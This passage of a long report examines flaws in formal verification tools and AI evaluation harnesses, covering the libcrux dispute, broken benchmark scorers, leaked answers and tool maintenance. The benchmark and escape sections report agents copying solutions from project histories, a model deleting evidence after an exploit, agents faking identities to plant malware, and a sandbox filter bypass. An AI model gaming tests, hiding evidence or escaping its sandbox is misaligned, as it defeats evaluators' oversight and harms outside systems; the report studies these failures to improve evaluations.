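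Symbolic concludes that every proof built on this function is worthless, which is probably too strong. The assumptions describe what the processor does, so most of the proofs might still hold if someone corrected the definition. But the definition and the assumptions contradict each other, so a later proof that used both could establish any statement, even a false one.

### Which claims hold up

Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, researchers founded Cryspen to turn their work on verified cryptography into a business. Symbolic sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a direct competitor to hpke-rs. Symbolic accuses Cryspen of blocking its account, closing its proposed fixes and then adopting them under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. Bhargavan's post doesn't discuss these accusations, though it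 asks reviewers to work "constructively" and to be patient.

The technical claims are easier to judge than the conduct. Anyone can check by hand that the constant is wrong. Cryspen's own documentation also supports the charge that it claimed too much. In the introduction to *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), it listed serialization and the general code for high-level algorithms as formally verified, and these are the areas where Symbolic found admitted modules. It wrote in the contributor guide for *libcrux 0.0.3* that most of the library's code was verified. In his slides for the 2025 OpenSSL Conference, Bhargavan also described the ML-KEM and ML-DSA implementations as formally verified, without the qualifications in his later post.

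Bhargavan's sentence about the verified code is defensible if read literally. None of the three ML-KEM errors Symbolic reported made the program compute a wrong result, and the faulty signature code was in unverified modules. But a reader of the status page would have thought that much more of the code was verified.

Cryspen did change its description of libcrux. An earlier introduction called it "the formally verified crypto library". In the newer one, Cryspen says that libcrux "includes" verified code, warns that it is in pre-release and asks anyone who wants to use it in production to contact the maintainers first. In June 2026, Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a new company, CE Labs, and kept the verification tools (*Announcing CE Labs*, 2026). By then, Symbolic had also criticized one of those tools, hax, in *The Verification Facade* (2026).

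### Where bugs in verified systems usually are

Earlier research mostly agrees with Bhargavan about where to look for bugs. In 2011, a team tested C compilers on random programs. Keles, in a blog post on formal verification and testing, reports that the tests found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in Clang, both ordinary compilers. They found only two in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, and both were in its unverified parser. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined formally verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together. The bugs in those systems likely came from wrong assumptions about the unverified parts.

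Libcrux partly fits this pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are the ML-KEM errors and the faulty multiplication. These numbers don't show how common each kind of error is, since Kobeissi chose where to look.

Random testing of the kind used on CompCert would have missed those four, because it detects wrong output and the program's output was right. A tester would have had to run the specification itself, and a single run with d = 1 and x = 0 would have exposed the wrong constant. Cryspen is now experimenting with specifications written in Rust, which should make such tests easier.

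Specifications will probably remain a weak point as long as people translate them by hand. Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues point out in *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography* that official standards consist of semi-formal English, formulas and pseudocode, and often don't suit formal verification. Somebody has to rewrite them before code can be verified against them.

Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether their automated tests ran those proofs.

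### What the outside review found, and what it cost

Symbolic's readers compared the specification with the standard, and the documentation with the build files. Cryspen's automated checks did neither. Comparing the documentation with the build files could easily be automated, since a short script could generate the status page from the list of modules that F* actually checked. Comparing the specification with the standard needs a person who understands the standard, although some of the clues were simple, such as the neighbouring lemmas for 1, 4 and 10 bits, which all contained the right number.

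Symbolic doesn't say in its posts how many hours the work took or what it cost. It describes the search for the three ML-KEM errors as "one fork and a careful read", and its answer is dated the same day as Bhargavan's invitation. The review therefore appears to have taken very little work, but Symbolic already knew some of the code, since it had published the first flaws it found in Cryspen's libraries a week earlier. Cryspen, which calls itself a small team, also had to investigate the reports, repair the code and write advisories.

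Microsoft has organised the verification of its own library, SymCrypt, around this kind of reading. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that people review the formal versions of the standards while AI agents write the proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) adds that a label in the source code marks which parts the proofs cover. The team also tests its models of processor instructions against real hardware, which would quickly expose a multiplication that ignores one of its inputs.

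Proofs are becoming cheap to produce. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that wrote the proofs for a production library in 11.4 hours for $466.99. Mechanical checks stop the AI from faking success, for instance by deleting a statement it was supposed to prove. But people still had to supply the top-level specifications. A wrong constant there could waste the whole run or, if the code contained the same mistake, lead to a valid proof of the wrong thing.

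## Errors in open-source software for evaluating AI models

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, so developers and governments give it test tasks and count its successes. An evaluation harness is the program that runs these tests. No official standard defines what a score of 70% on a programming test should mean, whereas people who doubt a cryptographic specification can compare it with the official standard.

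### What a harness does

A harness gives the model a task, records what it does and scores the result. If the model can run commands, it normally works in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. A model that acts as an agent also needs a scaffold, the prompts, tools and control logic that turn its text into actions.

Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, is a general framework for building such tests. The research group EleutherAI maintains lm-evaluation-harness, which mainly runs question-and-answer benchmarks. SWE-bench is a family of programming benchmarks with its own scoring software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench works. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before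 the fix, and writes a patch. The scoring software then runs tests that are hidden from the model. Some of them failed before the fix and should now pass, and the others passed before and must still pass.

An UNSAT verdict from a verifier is true or false, but a benchmark score is a measurement, so there is no formal notion of soundness to test it against. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, propose two conditions that come close:

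- Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

People have to judge task validity and outcome validity task by task. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported their results.

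Scoring errors in either direction can cause harm. A harness that understates a model's hacking skills could lead a developer to release something dangerous, and one that overstates its programming skills could lead a company to trust the model with work it can't do. By contrast, a verifier that fails to prove a true property only wastes an engineer's time.

### Different harnesses, different scores

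The best-known early case involved MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In 2023, Hugging Face's public leaderboard used EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, which gave Meta's LLaMA 65B a score of about 49%. The benchmark's original code gave the same model about 64%. The original code compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, while the harness compared the probabilities of whole answers. Both methods are defensible, but their scores are not comparable. EleutherAI later changed the harness to match the original code.

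Tests of agents have more parts that can differ. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 trials that cost about $40,000. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another, so the choice of scaffold could determine which company's models scored higher. Another benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if the answer couldn't be found, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the scorer counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

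The team also had to fix software that the harnesses depend on. One library that connects harnesses to models initially didn't support GPT-5's reasoning settings. Some providers switched to a different model under the same name without notice, or served versions with different numerical precision under the same name. Trusting a score therefore also requires trusting the provider's servers, which outsiders can't inspect.

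Kapoor and colleagues checked three benchmarks for obstacles such as a crashing browser or a missing file, and found that agents met at least one in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Not every obstacle caused the failure, but a low score may partly reflect a bad setup.

### A scorer that rewards doing nothing

τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customer service requests. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should refuse, and the scorer checks this by looking at whether the database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged. It scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

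A simplified version with 100 tasks shows how the bug distorts the results. Suppose 62 tasks are possible and 38 are impossible. A working agent completes 25 of the possible tasks and correctly refuses 10 of the impossible ones.

| Agent | Possible tasks completed (of 62) | Impossible tasks passed (of 38) | Reported score | Score if a refusal must be explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 38 | 38% | 0% |
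| Tries every task | 25 | 10 | 35% | 35% |

The bug can even raise an agent's score when it crashes. If the working agent crashed on a random half of the tasks, and a crash counted as an empty response, its expected score would be halfway between its usual 35% and the 38% for empty responses. Requiring the agent to tell the customer why it can't make the change would fix both problems.

The same benchmark has a smaller flaw in the other kind of task. For 2% of airline tasks, the scorer only checks whether the response contains a certain piece of text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. WebArena, a benchmark about using websites, uses a language model as a judge, and the judge accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A".

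### Tests that accept wrong answers or reject right ones

Programming benchmarks usually score a patch by running tests, but those tests can be too weak. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generated extra tests for SWE-bench and found wrong patches that had passed the original tests. According to Zhu and colleagues, the problem affected 5.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that human experts had screened, and 7.7% in Lite, another subset. Correcting the scores changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

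KernelBench tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips. Its fuzzer tried random numbers as inputs but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. The benchmark therefore passed code that would have failed on other shapes, and it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

A patch can pass good tests and still not be useful. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR adjusted for variation in maintainers' decisions. But the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would, and maintainers can reject correct code, so the result doesn't mean that half the patches were wrong.

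OpenAI found many errors that cause tests to reject correct solutions. It examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another, the description covered one bug while the tests covered three.

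The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI selected. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from different developers. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a human researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a panel of engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimates the overall share at about 30%.

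The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. Some of these tasks were too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault. About another 25% had tests that were too strict or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. A model that solved every task except these would score about 75%, so the leading model must have passed some of them too. It could have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original fix or found it somewhere.

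The errors an audit finds depend on which results it examines. OpenAI's February audit started from tasks that a model often failed, so it mainly found tests that reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues looked for incorrect patches among those that had passed. A benchmark can have both kinds of error, and they may partly cancel out in the total score without making any single result more reliable.

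### Answers within the model's reach

Benchmarks often use public software projects, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI tested models from three companies and got each to reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes.

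An agent can also find answers during the test. SWE-bench gives it a copy of a project from before the fix, but some copies still contained later changes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench but copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project history. Counting those answers as failures would lower its score to about 61%.

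The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), about two models from the company Poolside, reports that all four agent benchmarks the developers used had answers available in project histories or through web search. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions in this way.

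Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack, an AI system that searches a benchmark for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of those benchmarks. The most damaging flaws came from letting the agent and the scorer share an environment, or from trusting results that the agent could alter. The findings show that this kind of cheating is possible, but don't show that models on public leaderboards did it.

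The team then had another AI system repair the benchmarks while BenchJack kept attacking them. On the four better-designed benchmarks, the share of tasks that BenchJack could cheat on fell below 10%, and for WebArena and OSWorld it reached zero within three rounds. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, BenchJack soon found new ways to cheat after each patch, because fixing individual mistakes doesn't separate the agent from the scorer. As with the SMT fuzzers, a result of zero means only that this attacker found nothing more.

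NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models may have had chances to learn such tricks in training. The next model may therefore exploit a flaw that no model exploited last year.

### How common the errors are

The largest audit so far, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.7 to read the instructions, environment and scoring rules of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported that 25.7% of the tasks had problems that made them unsolvable.

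| Field | Tasks | Share with a major problem |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medical | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and other media | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

The auditor found major problems about three times as often in safety benchmarks as in coding benchmarks, which have received most of the public criticism. About half of the problems in safety benchmarks concerned scoring. Safety tasks need a language model to grade a long response against a list of criteria more often than mathematics tasks, which usually have one right answer that a program can check.

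The auditor makes mistakes too. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of 56 sampled major findings and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% figure applied everywhere, the overall rate would be closer to 19% than 26%. The sample came from 12 benchmarks that developers commonly use to show what their models can do, so it supports the safety figure less strongly. The auditor also missed some errors in Terminal-Bench 2, finding 14 of the 21 problems that the team used to compare its findings with repairs the benchmark's maintainers had proposed independently.

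Leaving out the tasks with reported problems raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some models' rankings. An auditor that sees agents fail a task might be too quick to blame the task, and leaving out tasks that agents fail would automatically raise scores. The team tested for this bias statistically and concludes that it doesn't explain the extra problems found by reading agents' records.

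### Agents that got out of their tests

A harness for agents may run a model that is good at hacking. An error in its sandbox or network settings could let the model attack outside systems, whereas a bug in Z3 can produce a false proof but not an attack. An agent that reaches the internet when it shouldn't may also find the answers to its test, which would make its score unreliable.

On August 5, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had gone beyond their tests. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent faked identities to plant malware and another broke into a real website. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions in the UK tests.

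The UK tests were permissive and involved real external systems. An agent in such a test may not need to breach the sandbox, because the evaluators have already left a way out. Even perfect sandbox software wouldn't help if its settings allowed the agent to connect to outside systems. This resembles the libcrux dispute, where the tools worked but the build settings turned off checking for certain proofs.

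Sandbox software can itself have faults. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes one in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used commercial product. Researchers at the security startup AIR demonstrated that an agent could get around the filter that restricts it to approved network addresses and send data elsewhere. An evaluator who set the right restrictions could therefore have had less protection than expected.

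### Remedies and the evidence for them

Reading the transcripts of agents' runs has exposed errors that the scores alone did not show. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their transcripts for suspicious behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand. They found eight cases in which agents had got the benchmark's answers online. They also learned that an agent in τ-bench's official code had real test tasks among its worked examples. They had already paid for its runs and had to discard the results.

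Transcript review can only catch cheating after it has happened, and Wang, Li and colleagues cite several studies in which automatic detectors missed it. They also mention an Anthropic model that used an exploit and then deleted the evidence. Poolside's developers removed the leaked histories, ran a judge model over all their transcripts and reviewed the results by hand. They found no significant cheating.

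Another method is to run agents whose correct score is known in advance, much as researchers test verifiers on properties they know to be false. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and a reference solution should pass. Running a do-nothing agent takes almost no effort and can expose large scoring errors, as it did on τ-bench, where such an agent beat GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues also applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark. In trial runs, agents passed one kind of task every time, which led the team to a shortcut in the test network. Closing it reduced success rates by 10%. A separate error had inflated the results by 32.5%, because the scorer gave credit if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

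Running a reference solution can't reveal tests that are too strict, because the same programmers usually wrote both together. For example, the original patch for the "get_annotation" task passes its tests. Finding the error in that task requires a second correct solution from someone who hasn't seen the first, or a reviewer who compares the tests with the task description.

Replicating another group's results can expose faults in the evaluation harness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, reproduced OpenAI's published GPT-5.4 results on SWE-Bench Pro using a different framework, Harbor. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that its first large runs revealed several problems in Harbor, which CAIS helped fix. The matching scores are good evidence that neither group made a large mistake in running the test, but they can't show that the tasks were fair,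 because both groups used the same ones. OpenAI considers about 30% of those tasks broken.

Benchmarks also change after release. OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, relied on live websites, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section stopped working when those sites changed. This lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment at release, and *Every benchmark is broken* proposes detailed version control, so that people can see which tasks changed between two results. The case for these measures is strong, but most of the evidence is about the damage that happens without them.

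In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score that excludes broken tasks. A buyer could then see whether a two-point lead disappears when those tasks are removed.

These remedies depend on someone making the repairs, and maintainers have responded very differently. SWE-bench's developers called the leaked project history an ordinary bug. Their code for removing it had proved insufficient, so they patched the code. The Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers proposed changes to 22 tasks. Poolside sent its fixes to the official projects. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checked the entire benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable, but nobody replied when these findings were reported to the project.

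## Who maintains the tools and who pays for them

A bug report helps users only if someone with the time and knowledge acts on it. For many verification tools, that means a handful of people at a university or in a company's research group.

### Z3's small team at Microsoft

Microsoft Research created Z3. Microsoft's *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover* reports that two of its researchers, Nikolaj Bjørner and Leonardo de Moura, won the 2019 Herbrand Award for their work on theorem proving. De Moura now works on Lean. Bjørner is still a maintainer of Z3 and made all the visible release commits of early February 2026 in Z3's history. (A commit is a recorded change to the code.)

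The group around him appears to be small. Z3's log shows that he and Lev Nachmanson were the only people who changed its build and test workflows between June 1 and 6, 2026. The other changes came from Copilot, the coding agent of Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and from Dependabot, a program that updates dependencies. In Z3's *Workflow Suggestions* (2026), an AI agent that reviews the repository referred to the "small Z3 maintainer team" and reported that some outside contributors had waited months or years for a review of their proposed changes. The agent inferred this partly from the proposals' low ID numbers, so it may have overstated the delays.

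Releases of Z3's Python package come in bursts. The package's page, *an efficient SMT solver library*, lists six releases in 2025 and 13 in 2026 up to November 11. Five of those 13 came out between February 7 and 19, and the next did not come out until July 17. A user who installs Z3 from this package could have waited nearly five months for a fix that was already in the source code.

Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, listed 152 open issues for Z3 in October 2024. GitHub's count includes proposed changes and requests of every kind, so there were probably far fewer open soundness bugs.

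### University teams

α,β-CROWN had nine people on its 2026 competition team, all from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. A student, Xiangru Zhong, led it together with a professor, Huan Zhang. Two of the tool's main foundations are the auto_LiRPA library and the β-CROWN algorithm, which researchers published in 2020 and 2021. Of the people who wrote those two papers, only Zhang was on the 2026 team.

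This is to be expected when students write much of the code and then graduate. Some of the earlier developers may still help, since Ladner and colleagues also list UCLA, Drexel and Duke among the tool's organisations. But a user who finds a fault in the older code may depend on one professor who remembers it, or on a student who has to learn it first.

Marabou's developers include Omri Isac and Guy Katz at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Haoze Wu at Amherst College. Desmartin and colleagues, who wrote the verified checker for Marabou's proofs, also include researchers from Heriot-Watt, Southampton and the company Imandra. Marabou did not compete in 2026, and its developers never found the exact cause of the false proofs that SoundnessBench exposed. A lack of staff could explain both, but there is no direct evidence of this.

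Groups at Stanford University and the University of Iowa lead the work on cvc5. Even in a larger project like this, a specialised component may depend on the person who built it. After TBTL found the bug in the finite-field solver, Alex Ozdemir, who had helped create that solver, reviewed the fix.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, owns the evaluation framework Inspect. The institute uses Inspect for its own tests, so it has a direct reason to fix the framework's faults.

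Public money funds much of the research on neural network verification. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge grants from the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, the US defence research agency DARPA and the German Research Foundation. Such grants usually pay for a project with an end date. If people keep using a tool after the project ends, its developers have to find time to repair it during their next project.

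### The closed parts of open toolchains

A table in the 2026 VNN-COMP report lists the licences each tool needs. It lists none for Vibecheck, Bright or nnenum, although their developers mention the commercial solver Gurobi in their descriptions of the tools. The table below combines both sources.

| Place | Tool | People on the team | Commercial or closed parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 9 | Gurobi, for certain benchmarks |
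| 2 | Vibecheck | 2 | Gurobi |
| 3 | PyRAT | 5 | The tool itself |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2 | Gurobi |
| 5 | NNV | 4 | MATLAB |
| 6 | CORA | 4 | MATLAB |
| 7 | Bright | 2 | Gurobi |
| 8 | n2v | 4 | None listed |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 1 | None listed |
| 10 | ACT | 2 | Gurobi, optional |
| 11 | nnenum | 3 | Gurobi, optional |
| 12 | SobolBox | 1 | None listed |
| 13 | Agate | 1 | Full source only on request |

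The top seven tools are all closed or use commercial software for at least some problems. Academics may hardly notice, because Gurobi gives them free licences and PyRAT's owner, the French public research institute CEA-List, offers one for research. A company that wants to repeat a published result may have to pay. It also can't inspect Gurobi's code if it suspects the solver caused a false proof.

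Removing a closed-source component takes work. Vanderbilt University's NNV team rewrote its MATLAB tool in Python as n2v, partly to make it easier for others to adopt. n2v is fully open source and uses the free solver HiGHS, but it finished behind NNV in the 2026 competition. The same four people entered both tools, so they now have two verifiers to maintain.

MathWorks, which sells MATLAB, and SafeIntelligence, a verification company, paid for the competition's computing. MathWorks stands to benefit if tools that need MATLAB succeed. There is no sign that this affected the results, and anyone can recalculate the scores from the published files.

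Ladner and colleagues write that running every entry on Amazon's servers has a "high financial cost", but they don't give a figure. The time limits on all the benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours, so one slow tool could occupy a server for six days. The organisers hope the evaluation software they released will eventually let the contest stop using Amazon's servers, but they recognise that some entrants may not have their own server. Not having one would matter most to people like David Shriver, who built Agate without institutional support.

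### Whether anyone gets credit for repairs

Developers have fixed most of the bugs that fuzzing teams reported in Z3 and cvc5, although researchers often complain that academic careers reward new methods and newly discovered bugs more than repairs. The developers fixed 73% of the ETH team's 1,825 reports, 79% of the bugs CAST found in its 90-day trial and 89% of those from Once4All. The true repair rates are probably higher, because some reports may have been duplicates or not bugs at all. The ETH reports alone led to about five fixes a week for five years across the two projects.

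The developers can also fix bugs quickly. Winterer and Su found that cvc5 gave a wrong answer on a formula with a single condition, tan(sin(sin a)) > a. The bug got a "major" label, and a cvc5 developer fixed it promptly. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour.

Finding a bug can take much longer than fixing it. Park, Winterer and colleagues (2021) describe a soundness bug that had been in CVC4's string solver for almost four years. The fuzzing campaigns therefore suggest that the big solvers suffered more from too little searching for bugs than from too little fixing, at least for bugs that come with a short example.

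A solver may prove a property today and fail to prove it tomorrow because someone renamed a variable. Users often blame bad luck or the way they wrote the query. Cebeci (2025) examines 11 such unstable queries in Z3, six of which were unstable because of bugs in the solver. The researchers fixed all six with three patches, which Z3's developers accepted. The work was slow and manual, but it led to a publication, so academic incentives don't rule out repairs.

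The evidence is worse for smaller projects. The false proofs in Marabou remain unexplained, and nobody replied to the report of unsolvable tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. However, Shriver fixed Agate's counterexample bug and improved its tests after the competition ended, though no employer was paying him to.

VNN-COMP gives no bonus for a fast answer, so a tool gets the same points whether it takes one second or just meets the time limit. The competition rewards coverage, because a tool scores nothing on a benchmark it can't handle. The top three tools, Vibecheck, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, also took part in the most benchmarks.

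Coverage encourages developers to write code for particular benchmarks. The NNV team chooses its method according to the benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team keeps its competition entry in a separate repository and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the results. So a user who picks α,β-CROWN because it won is supposed to run a different version from the one the organisers tested. But NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs on a wide range of the contest's benchmarks without tuning.

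### AI agents in Z3's repository

On January 21, 2026, Z3 gained an AI workflow for one of the most important maintenance tasks, confirming that a reported soundness bug is real. Copilot wrote the instructions, with Bjørner as co-author. According to Z3's *Soundness Bug Detector & Reproducer* (2026), the workflow has four main steps:

1. The agent picks up issues with the label "soundness" or "bug", either when someone posts one or in a daily batch of up to ten.
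2. It extracts the formula from the report and, if necessary, builds the latest version of Z3.
3. It runs the formula with several settings. If Z3 returns SAT, the agent checks the solution, and if Z3 returns UNSAT, the agent looks for a proof that it can validate.
4. It posts a comment with the formula, the commands and the result.

The agent isn't allowed to change Z3's code or close an issue, so people still decide whether there is a bug and how to fix it. This is sensible because a mistaken comment does much less damage than a mistaken repair. But if a report doesn't make the right answer clear, the agent is instructed to reproduce whatever the reporter saw. It could then confirm that Z3 returns UNSAT without establishing whether UNSAT is wrong.

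The workflow doesn't seem to have lasted long in this form. By April 13, Bjørner had deleted its instructions and those of four other agents, 1,711 lines in total, in a commit titled *remove stale aw files*. The title suggests that the instructions were already out of use, but it doesn't show why the project stopped using them or how many bugs the agent had reproduced.

Other agents continued to work on Z3, including one that runs standard tools for finding memory errors in the solver's own code (Z3, 2026). But the agents also need maintenance. Z3's *workflow suggestion agent* records that an access token expired and all the AI workflows that used it failed until Bjørner switched them to another method.

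Security rules can also limit what agents read. When the agent behind the workflow suggestions ran in May, a filter stopped it from reading 33 items that didn't meet the required level of approval. Filters like this protect an agent from hidden instructions in text that strangers post, but an agent that reads only approved text could also miss strangers' reports of soundness bugs.

Twice in June, the maintainers responded to automation that had gone wrong. On June 5, Copilot added an AI workflow to build F*, the language used in the libcrux proofs, with the newest version of Z3. Bjørner removed the workflow the next day, and Copilot wrote an ordinary script for the same job. A script runs the same steps every time without an AI model, so it's probably the better choice for a routine build.

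The other episode involved a collection of about 2,700 test cases from past Z3 issues. On June 3, Nachmanson added a nightly check, written with Copilot's help, to compare Z3's current answers with stored ones for some of these cases. The check never ran because the nightly job had no permission to read the private repository that held the test files. The job still appeared as a success because he had set up the check so that it could not make the job fail. Similarly, the libcrux build could finish normally without checking some of the proofs.

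Nachmanson noticed within a day and moved the check to the private repository, where it now fails visibly if the nightly version of Z3 is out of date. Outsiders can read Z3's code, but they can't see this test collection or its results.

AI also helps write the solver. On June 14, Nachmanson added a method for finding whole-number solutions from a paper by Bromberger and Weidenbach. Z3's log lists Claude Fable 5 and Copilot as co-authors of the change. A mistake in this method would more likely produce a bad solution than a false UNSAT, and Z3 can check solutions. Code that rules out solutions needs more careful review, whether a person or an AI writes it.

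### Tools that nobody wrote by hand

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines several published techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics chips that they call "(maybe new)". People who design an algorithm normally know whether it resembles earlier work, but an AI produced this code, and Wehbe and Bak aren't sure whether the solver is new.

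Vibecheck still performed strongly, coming second in both tracks with no penalised answers in the regular one. Bak and Wehbe also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that came 11th with 58 penalties. Many of those penalties may have been for invalid counterexamples, so the comparison doesn't prove that the AI-written tool is more reliable. But it doesn't support the idea that older code is safer because people have worked on it for years.

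Bak's experience probably helped. He wrote the original nnenum and helps organise VNN-COMP, so he knows what a verifier should do and where such tools usually fail. Someone without that knowledge could give Claude Code the same task and miss a false proof.

If Vibecheck returns a false UNSAT, its developers will probably ask an AI agent to find the cause. This may work well when there is a counterexample to test against. It is harder to make sure that the repair doesn't introduce another error, because the developers don't have the knowledge of the code that they would have gained by writing it all themselves. They would need to test the repair on a large set of problems with known answers, but one existing set, SoundnessBench, missed quite severe faults when its creators deliberately broke two other verifiers.

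Microsoft researchers tried to build such tests into the development process. *How to train your program verifier* (RiSE MSR, 2026) describes how they asked Copilot to write a script that would call Copilot repeatedly to build a verifier for Python programs. Their instructions included downloading many real programs, having a language model plant a subtle bug and checking whether the verifier found it. The method can produce many tests with little effort, but if similar models plant the bugs and write the verifier, both may overlook the same kinds of mistake.

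Proof certificates are a better solution for tools that can produce them. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) report that a coding agent built a complete SMT solver without any human-written code. The solver handles formulas about equality and unspecified functions. For example, it should return UNSAT for "a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b)", because equal inputs must give equal outputs. It is competitive with other solvers on standard benchmarks and writes a Lean proof when it returns UNSAT.

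Lean checks the reasoning, so a user can trust a proved verdict without understanding the solver's code, as long as the Lean statement matches the original formula. Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs in VNN-COMP are harder to trust because the competition doesn't require certificates, and existing proof formats for neural networks cover only some architectures.

If two people can use AI to build a leading verifier in two months, researchers also have less reason to spend that time repairing somebody else's tool. But in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, the formal verification company Galois argues that the field should concentrate on "porting and unifying mature tools instead of continually reinventing them". Galois would benefit from investment in such work, but its complaint has some basis. By its account, researchers have produced dozens of incompatible mathematical models across areas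 such as the C language, computer memory and programs that run in parallel.

A new verifier can expose mistakes in existing ones, provided it doesn't copy their code or repeat their developers' misunderstandings. The field could use both new tools and maintenance of existing ones, but a new tool helps for longer if somebody plans to maintain it.

### Ways to pay for upkeep

A company research group can support a tool for longer than most research grants last. Microsoft has kept at least one expert on the SMT solver Z3 for many years. The drawback is that one company decides how many people work on a tool that many other organisations depend on. Amazon, for example, relies on SMT solvers for its cloud, so it has good reason to care about their upkeep.

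Public research institutes can also offer permanent jobs. Four members of the PyRAT team work at CEA-List, and one works at the software company OCamlPro. But CEA-List keeps PyRAT's code closed, so public employment doesn't guarantee that outsiders can inspect a tool.

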